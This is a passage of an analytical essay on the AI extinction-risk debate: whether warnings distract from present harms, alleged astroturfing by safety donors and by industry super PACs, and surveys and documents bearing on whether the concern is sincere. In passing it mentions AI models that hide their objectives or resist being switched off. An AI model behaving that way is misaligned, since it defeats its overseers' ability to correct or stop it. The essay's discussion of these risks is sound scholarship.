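|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% |

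Discrimination appears in 87 documents, 37 of which set out measures against it in some detail. The risk at the centre of most extinction warnings, that AI will pursue goals of its own, appears in 38, and 10 of those set out measures in similar detail. A subject that appears so rarely seems unlikely to have pushed the others off the federal agenda. Security is more likely to have done so, and some safety advocates do present catastrophic risk as a matter of national security. But the count combines six years into one total. Testing for crowding out would require comparing documents from before and after a burst of warnings, and the months around Coxon's resignation in September 2026 would be a good period to use.

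Critics also blame journalists. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that academic ethicists complain about doomsayers and the reporters who invite their predictions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned harms to society such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights problems, with discrimination alone in 13%. Fewer than 2% mentioned environmental damage, so if extinction has crowded out any present harm in the press, it is most likely that one. Paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, and the count gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item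 on an inside page.

Mostly different researchers work on the two concerns. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If a funder stopped paying for research on deceptive models, those researchers would therefore not automatically switch to studying biased hiring software. But the funder could move the money to the other field, and both groups say they have too little funding.

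### From a story to a law

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) study how a story turns into policy, which even a complete count of documents and articles wouldn't explain. They use the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that institutions adopt and act on, to compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to wipe people out unless governments step in. Marc Andreessen, in his techno-optimist manifesto, promises abundance if governments stay out of the way. DAIR, in its research philosophy, puts communities harmed by technology first. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three texts present the future as fixed unless people accept the writer's remedy, which makes other policies harder to imagine.

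They see traces of each story in government policy. They think Biden's executive order of October 2023, which placed duties on developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, treats computing power as a measure of danger and neglects harm to workers and the economy. They connect the EU's AI Act with the scholars who study present harms, which is hard to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's account, in which fear of extinction undermined the law. President Trump's order of January 2025 refers to American leadership in AI and resembles Andreessen's manifesto.

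A resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that one led to the other, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries". The officials and the campaigners may have been reacting to the same events. Biden's order can also be read in more than one way. Grunewald cited it as evidence against distraction, because it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, removing its provisions on discrimination along with those on dangerous models, and a narrative about national leadership displaced both concerns.

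The critics have better evidence from Britain. Its government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle discrimination and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, though Oldenburg and Papyshev still describe the institute as covering both present and future harms. The government said the institute needed to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI helping people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In this case a government did put present harms aside in favour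 of larger dangers, though the dangers it named fell well short of extinction.

### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Safety advocates usually reply that addressing either concern helps with the other. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan (TIME, August 2023), argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The Noema essay argues from the opposite side that a return to present concerns would also work against long-term dangers. Each camp expects the other to benefit from its own programme, which may be true but is also convenient to believe. A policy group that included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, took neither side and said that present harms and uncertain future ones both "warrant urgent attention" (VentureBeat, *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*).

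Some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk. If a law let outsiders test models before release, they could catch a model that rejects women's job applications or one that hides its objectives. Protecting whistleblowers also helps with both, since employees can report either problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, finds that safety and ethics researchers share several research problems and recommends that they start with those.

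Other measures help with only present harms or only extinction risk, so a company with one team to spare has to choose between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing bigoted and toxic material from a model's training data. This could make the model treat people more fairly, but someone who fears a system that resists being switched off might think it useless for preventing that.

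Definitions can also create a conflict. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" came to mean only the prevention of catastrophes by future systems. Researchers studying wrongful arrests would qualify for safety funding only if they could show that their project also reduced the risk of catastrophe. A parliament seeking evidence from AI safety experts would not invite people who had spent years studying discrimination. Companies could talk constantly about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. The scenario is hypothetical, but the British institute has gone some way towards it.

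Legislation could produce the most serious conflict. Suppose Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk that also overrode state AI laws, including those against discrimination in hiring and lending. Applicants rejected by a biased system would lose existing protection in exchange for action on a danger that may never arrive. Those who fear extinction most could avoid this by refusing to support any bill that overrides such laws.

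## The charge that the alarm is a paid campaign

Some opponents of AI regulation think a few rich donors paid to create the public's alarm about extinction. They are accusing the donors of astroturfing, which means paying for advocacy that looks like spontaneous public feeling while the sponsor stays hidden. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In 1985 Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received many letters promoting the insurance industry's interests, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf.

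Astroturfing requires both payment and concealment. If a foundation pays a charity's staff to warn about AI and lists the grant on its website, that is open advocacy funding, which environmental and gun-rights groups also rely on. If ten researchers agree in a group chat to share a friend's resignation post, they are coordinating, but nobody has paid them for their opinion. It would be astroturfing if a company paid ten strangers to say that AI had begun to frighten them and told them to hide the payment. Accusers on both sides often prove funding or coordination and then speak as if they had proved astroturfing.

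### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks's phrase echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks applies the phrase to organisations linked to effective altruism that press for tougher AI rules. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates served their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that the allegations were an attempt to intimidate them.

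The best evidence for the charge dates from October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to effective altruism, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed the fellows, some of whom worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and towards licensing rules that would suit companies with ties to the donors.

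Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, estimated in late 2023 that effective altruists had put a total of about half a billion dollars into what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem". Her total includes money for laboratories that do technical research as well as for groups that talk to the public, so it is much larger than the amount spent on persuasion.

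Some of the money goes to the media. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, pays for young reporters to work in established newsrooms, and says that donors have no input into what the reporters write. The Future of Life Institute also pays video makers and other online creators to cover AI risk. The table lists some of the larger or more frequently cited sums.

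| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Future of Life Institute, 2021 | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, a think tank, for work on AI and biological threats, 2023 | More than $15 million |
| Open Philanthropy | First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
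| Open Philanthropy | Kurzgesagt, an animation studio, for videos on effective altruism and the long-term future | Nearly $3 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | AI Futures Project, since 2024 | More than $2.5 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | AI Policy Institute | $2 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | Encode AI, 2025 | $516,000 |

Some of these donors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo calling such ties "The Anthropic knot" circulated in the White House in September 2026. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". In this view, a senator might hear the same warning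 from a think tank, a fellow on her own staff, a reporter and a popular video, and think the four sources are independent when one group of investors paid for all of them.

Most of the links in this account are real, but few are secret. Critics found many of the sums on the websites of the donors and the groups. Even when a grant is published online, though, the audience may not hear about it. A senator may never look up who pays the fellow who advises them, and a viewer may not know who paid for a cartoon. Politico's story caused a stir because it told people in Washington about publicly available information that few had looked for.

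In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These fellows were separate from those funded by safety donors.

### Fifteen minutes on a Tuesday evening

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the resignation "an op" and said there was no question about it. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story about the resignation just before 8 p.m., and Coxon's own posts followed within 20 minutes, from a barely used account. Within another 15 minutes, officers of Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project had shared his posts. Parker Thayer, a researcher who investigates the funding of left-wing causes, pointed out that Tallinn had given money to two of these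 groups and to an affiliate of the third. He asked what the odds were that the first three groups to comment would share a donor who had also invested in Anthropic.

The chance that three groups sharing a post have all had Tallinn's money depends on how many such groups he has funded. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that he has funded 70% of the American organisations that campaign on AI risk. The chance for any three of them is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If he has funded only 30%, it is about 3%. Tallinn is one of the field's largest donors, so a high share is plausible, and the coincidence would then be unremarkable. The speed is unremarkable too, because a national newspaper had published its story before Coxon posted anything, and people who follow AI news for a living could have seen it.

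Coxon clearly planned his publicity, because he must have spoken to the Journal in advance. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone, he said no. Evidence that an advocacy group had helped him would make that denial look dishonest, but it would show only coordination. Showing that the resignation was a paid operation would require evidence of a payment to Coxon or a promise of one.

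The Daily Wire treats Coxon's background as more significant. Brian Chau, who has led an advocacy group opposed to AI regulation, found Coxon's photograph on the website of Newspeak House, a London college and meeting place for people who work on politics and technology. The Daily Wire describes Newspeak House as an organisation that runs influence campaigns, and concludes that Coxon is or was a political operative. The photograph shows that he had some connection with the place, which might explain how he knew to approach a newspaper.

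It also infers from his short stay that he joined Anthropic intending to quit. Accounts of the stay range from six weeks (Stauffer, 2026, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*) to "five months maximum" (The Daily Wire). A short stay is consistent with a planned exit, but he could also have chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety and quickly been disappointed.

The proposed motive is harder to believe. The Daily Wire suggests that Anthropic used Coxon to slow the industry down because OpenAI's newest model had pushed Anthropic into second place. But Coxon accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives, and said that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. A ban then would have kept Anthropic in second place. The Daily Wire concludes more moderately than its opening suggests, saying that people should take the concerns seriously even if those who raise them have bad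 motives.

### Influencers, memes and a super PAC

Opponents of regulation have their own network, centred on Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it reports its donors and doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

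The funding of an offshoot, Build American AI, is harder to trace because the group is a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained when the group was about to start. Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026) reports that the group says it has $50 million in cash. One of its posts said that "Data centers are not evil".

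In spring 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the group's contractors had courted influencers with left-leaning audiences. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained in a statement, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), that the resulting TikTok and Instagram ads didn't disclose who had paid for them.

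The largest case appeared in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". It traces the campaigns to a marketing company called Urban Legend. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was among the targets. If the influencers were paid, this was astroturfing, because readers saw what looked like dozens of separate opinions and couldn't see the sponsor. The payments are only probable, though, because for most of the influencers the evidence is the pattern of their posts and not a contract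 or an invoice.

Earlier reports describe similar methods. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Tyler Johnston also traced a news site to consultants connected with Leading the Future's network, according to *The Influence Machine*, an essay on the industry's political spending. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy. Leading the Future has also sent over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

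The evidence of hidden sponsorship is stronger against the opponents of regulation than against the safety advocates they accuse of it. But Johnston or the publication he writes for produced much of the evidence against the opponents, and nobody seems to have searched safety advocates' online posts as thoroughly for signs of undisclosed payment.

The Trump administration's campaign is different because it is open. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor report, describes how the administration has cast effective altruists as the enemy. The best-known example is the Pentagon post about "Americanism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and an under secretary's description of its ideology as "dangerous".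 In the White House memo, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House accuses effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare.

Officials who post under their department's name aren't astroturfing, but they are telling a strategic narrative that shifts the question from whether AI is dangerous to what sort of people worry about it. Anthropic's leaders have tried to avoid the label. Dario Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term.

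### Ten thousand posts

In an analysis for Model Republic on 25 September 2026, Johnston tried to measure the online reaction to Coxon's resignation. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the view that AI safety is a bought or extremist cause. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

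All nine existed before September and rose sharply after the resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concludes that the accusation of a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

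The analysis is good evidence that well-connected organisations joined in, because their accounts are public. It is much weaker evidence that they drove the reaction. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so he was bound to find them promoting it, and different keywords might have turned up more ordinary users. He also had no matching sample of posts by safety advocates, who would surely have posted more in the same weeks, since everyone with an opinion on AI was writing about Coxon. A fairer measure would be each attack's daily share of all posts about AI.

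Sorting the posts with AI tools adds a smaller uncertainty, because the tools can misclassify sarcasm as sincerity or a quoted insult as the poster's own. A second person could check how often this happened by sorting a few hundred posts by hand.

Johnston is also a participant in the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and is behind Model Republic, and OpenAI has subpoenaed him. He acknowledges some facts that don't help his case, such as the large sums behind safety groups and the many hostile posts by commentators with no known link to the industry.

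Johnston's argument from timing has the same weakness as Thayer's. Thayer inferred a plan because three advocates with a common donor reacted to an event within minutes, and Johnston relies on dozens of critics, some of them with common donors, reacting to the same event within days. Like-minded people respond to big news at the same time whether or not anyone organises them. A shared draft, a list of talking points or a payment would be better evidence in either case.

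### What a grant does to a belief

Even if all the money in the table of donations went to people who warn about extinction, they could still mean what they say, because money can be connected with a belief in several ways. A donor may choose people who already hold the belief. A grant may lead someone to adopt it, as when a young researcher takes a job at a safety group for the salary and gradually comes to share her colleagues' fears. Or a grant may pay for time, staff and advertising that help someone spread a belief he already held.

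Donors could find out which effect is largest. A foundation that ranks its applicants could ask all of them about AI risk before deciding, then compare those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start out alike, apart from luck.

| Main effect of the money | Narrow winners and losers two years later |
|---|---|
| Selection | Both groups were unusually worried before they applied, and both still are |
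| Creation | The winners have become more worried than the losers |
| Amplification | Both groups are equally worried, but the winners publish and campaign far more |

No foundation seems to have published such a comparison. The best substitute is to check what people said before a grant and after it ended. Someone who keeps warning about AI risk after the grant ends probably didn't hold the belief for the money.

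Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million and received a seat on its board, but the gift didn't secure lasting agreement. Nine years later, OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the super PAC that opposes Open Philanthropy's allies.

The donors Curi interviewed also seem to have held their opinions before they started giving. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active among New York's effective altruists, started giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future raise money. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might attack them. Others gave similar reasons and said they were less concerned with party or particular policies. Donors prefer to give reasons that reflect well on them, but these reasons are consistent with the order of events.

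Payment is stronger evidence of insincerity for an influencer than for a researcher on a grant. The researcher usually chose the subject years earlier and decides what to write. If an influencer who had never mentioned chip exports posts a sponsor's article about them the week the money arrives, the influencer may agree with the article, but the payment is enough to explain the post.

Common funding does make agreement between groups weaker evidence. Five groups that reach the same conclusion independently are better evidence for it than one group is. But if a single donor picked all five because they already agreed with him, their agreement mostly reflects how he chose them. A senator should then count them as closer to one source than five, however honest each of them is.

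### Money in the November 2026 elections

Groups concerned with AI safety and AI companies' power outspent the industry's allies in the November 2026 midterm elections. Using federal records up to 6 November, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending at $44.4 million against $27.9 million. The figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a Tarbell Center publication. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats, slightly more than Gage's combined $72.3 million. Both totals are less than half the $170 million that *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes to the cryptocurrency industry.

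The comparison understates what the industry's allies spent on persuasion because it leaves out Build American AI's issue ads. It also overstates spending on warnings of extinction. Gage separates groups that fear catastrophic AI from "AI populists", who mainly object to the companies' power, but the $44.4 million covers both.

| Group | Money from | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
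| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic's staff and Dario Amodei | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Public First is the clearest example of an AI company paying for the safety side. Amodei gave $1 million, and according to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the same network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a network whose other work is already funded can raise more for campaigns. Anthropic announced its support publicly, so voters could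 know about it, but critics are right that an AI company is paying for part of the safety campaign.

The results are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, so many of them would have lost anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although they had an obvious reason to claim victory. Leading the Future avoided most close contests. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general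 election, and Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A Democratic primary in New York in June was a better test, because the swing between the parties couldn't affect it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, is 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

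## The evidence that the concern is sincere

The marketing, distraction and capture charges are all "clearly false", according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He gives three reasons:

1. AI experts with no ties to a big company are as worried as those who have them.
2. The heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. The supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

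Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers in effective altruism. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people whose sacrifices he cites, both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. He isn't a neutral judge, but most of his evidence is public.

His first reason concerns independent experts. If they are afraid, an informed person can evidently come to fear AI without being paid to, which makes it more plausible that an executive's fear is real. But their fear can't show that any particular executive is sincere.

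### AI researchers outside the big companies

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led that survey and a larger one the year before.

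For their 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. They offered payment, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table adds the averages from their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from... | Answers | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
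|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers.

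*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers hadn't included the main conferences on AI ethics.

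Dietterich is right about a fourth question, which went to every participant and had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes. The three questions in the table don't contain that assumption. It is fairer to criticize the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both support work on existential risk, and the paper's acknowledgments include Kokotajlo, the donor Jaan Tallinn and Alexander, among dozens of others.

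Worried people may also have been more willing to answer the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already committed to the concern don't explain the result.

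Even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation thinks the risk is zero, the 47% in the first row would amount to about 7% of those invited, or some 1,300 published researchers. That is still too many for the fear to be a corporate invention, but it would not come close to showing that half the field shares it.

Another survey seems to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The response rate was low. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.

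The two surveys are compatible because their questions differed. A researcher who thinks that fake news is certain and extinction has a 5% chance could name fake news as her biggest worry and still be among the half of Grace's respondents who gave extinction a chance of 5% or more. The London survey does refute the impression that most AI researchers think about extinction first. Even among Grace's respondents, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

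A researcher who fills in a questionnaire gets the same fee whatever she answers, so she has little reason to pretend. But the percentages are poor guides to the size of the danger. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Grace's respondents have also underestimated AI. They expected it to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, but it has already solved one.

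None of this quite establishes that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company staff. AI Impacts checked respondents from industry and universities separately, and both groups had medians of at least 5%. But "industry" covers far more than the leading laboratories, and nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of those laboratories' staff. The estimates we have from them come from individuals who chose to speak, and people with frightening numbers are the most likely to publish them. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the odds of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50%, and Marcus Williams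 of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

Concern has probably grown since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% had preferred slower progress and 39% faster, though the question was worded differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10%. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

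### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's second reason is easier to check because the documents are dated. On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei joined a strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The others present were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student. Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Anthropic was not founded until more than seven years later.

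The 62-page transcript shows that Amodei was taking the subject seriously when he had no AI product to promote. MIRI edited and paraphrased it before publication, so it isn't a reliable record of anyone's exact words. The debate was about how an institute should work on a danger, so it doesn't show how likely each speaker thought the danger was.

Amodei's preferred remedy is old too. In a July 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and asked of newcomers to the field, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He answers the same question at greater length in his 2026 essay on pacing. Even if pacing would now benefit Anthropic, Amodei had the idea before it did.

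In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". Elon Musk was warning about AI by 2014, nine years before he founded xAI.

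These early statements aren't independent of each other. Altman thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts of his two posts, so three of the five people at MIRI's 2013 discussion had some part in his best-known warning. Altman's and Amodei's statements are therefore not fully separate pieces of evidence.

### Emails, notes and office talk

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses it of abandoning its founding mission, made years of the founders' correspondence public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement".

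Altman was writing to Musk privately, with no public to impress, which supports his sincerity. But Musk was rich and well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support. Musk's lawyers allege that Altman exploited that fear to get Musk's money and the use of his name. Altman's blog post from three months earlier is evidence against the idea that he invented the concern to win Musk over, though it doesn't show how strongly he felt it.

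Other messages show founders managing OpenAI's public image. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, told Musk that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI came closer, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Outsiders had taken the "open" in OpenAI for a principle, but in private the two men treated it partly as a way to attract staff. Sutskever's reason for later secrecy, however, was a fear that an unscrupulous group might use published research to build a dangerous AI, a danger raised in the essay by Alexander that they were discussing. His email contains both a strategic narrative about openness and, apparently, a sincere worry about safety.

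A New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which Alexander quotes, describes how differently two of OpenAI's early leaders reacted to the same danger. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who gave executives a presentation on averting a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of laboratories and an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Brockman's own notes from that year, which also came out in the lawsuit, include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Anyone who cites the article as evidence of Amodei's sincerity should accept that it also makes Brockman look much less worried, although wanting a billion dollars doesn't rule out fear of extinction.

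The evidence about recent private conversations is mostly hearsay. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote, without naming anyone, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

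On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, so employees who owned them had a reason to keep quiet. Saying that a model can't be released would be an odd way for staff to raise a newly listed company's share price, although a cynic would answer that investors could also learn from the article that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale.

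### What people gave up

Making a sacrifice is better evidence of belief than giving a speech, for the reason given in the earlier example about warnings. Alexander cites several people who gave up very different amounts when they left AI companies.

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up the least. He was 75 when he left Google, which had paid $44 million a decade earlier for the small company he founded with two students. Alexander counts him among the experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, which was true only after he resigned. Hinton's loss was also personal. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and few scientists would invent a reason to think less of their own achievements.

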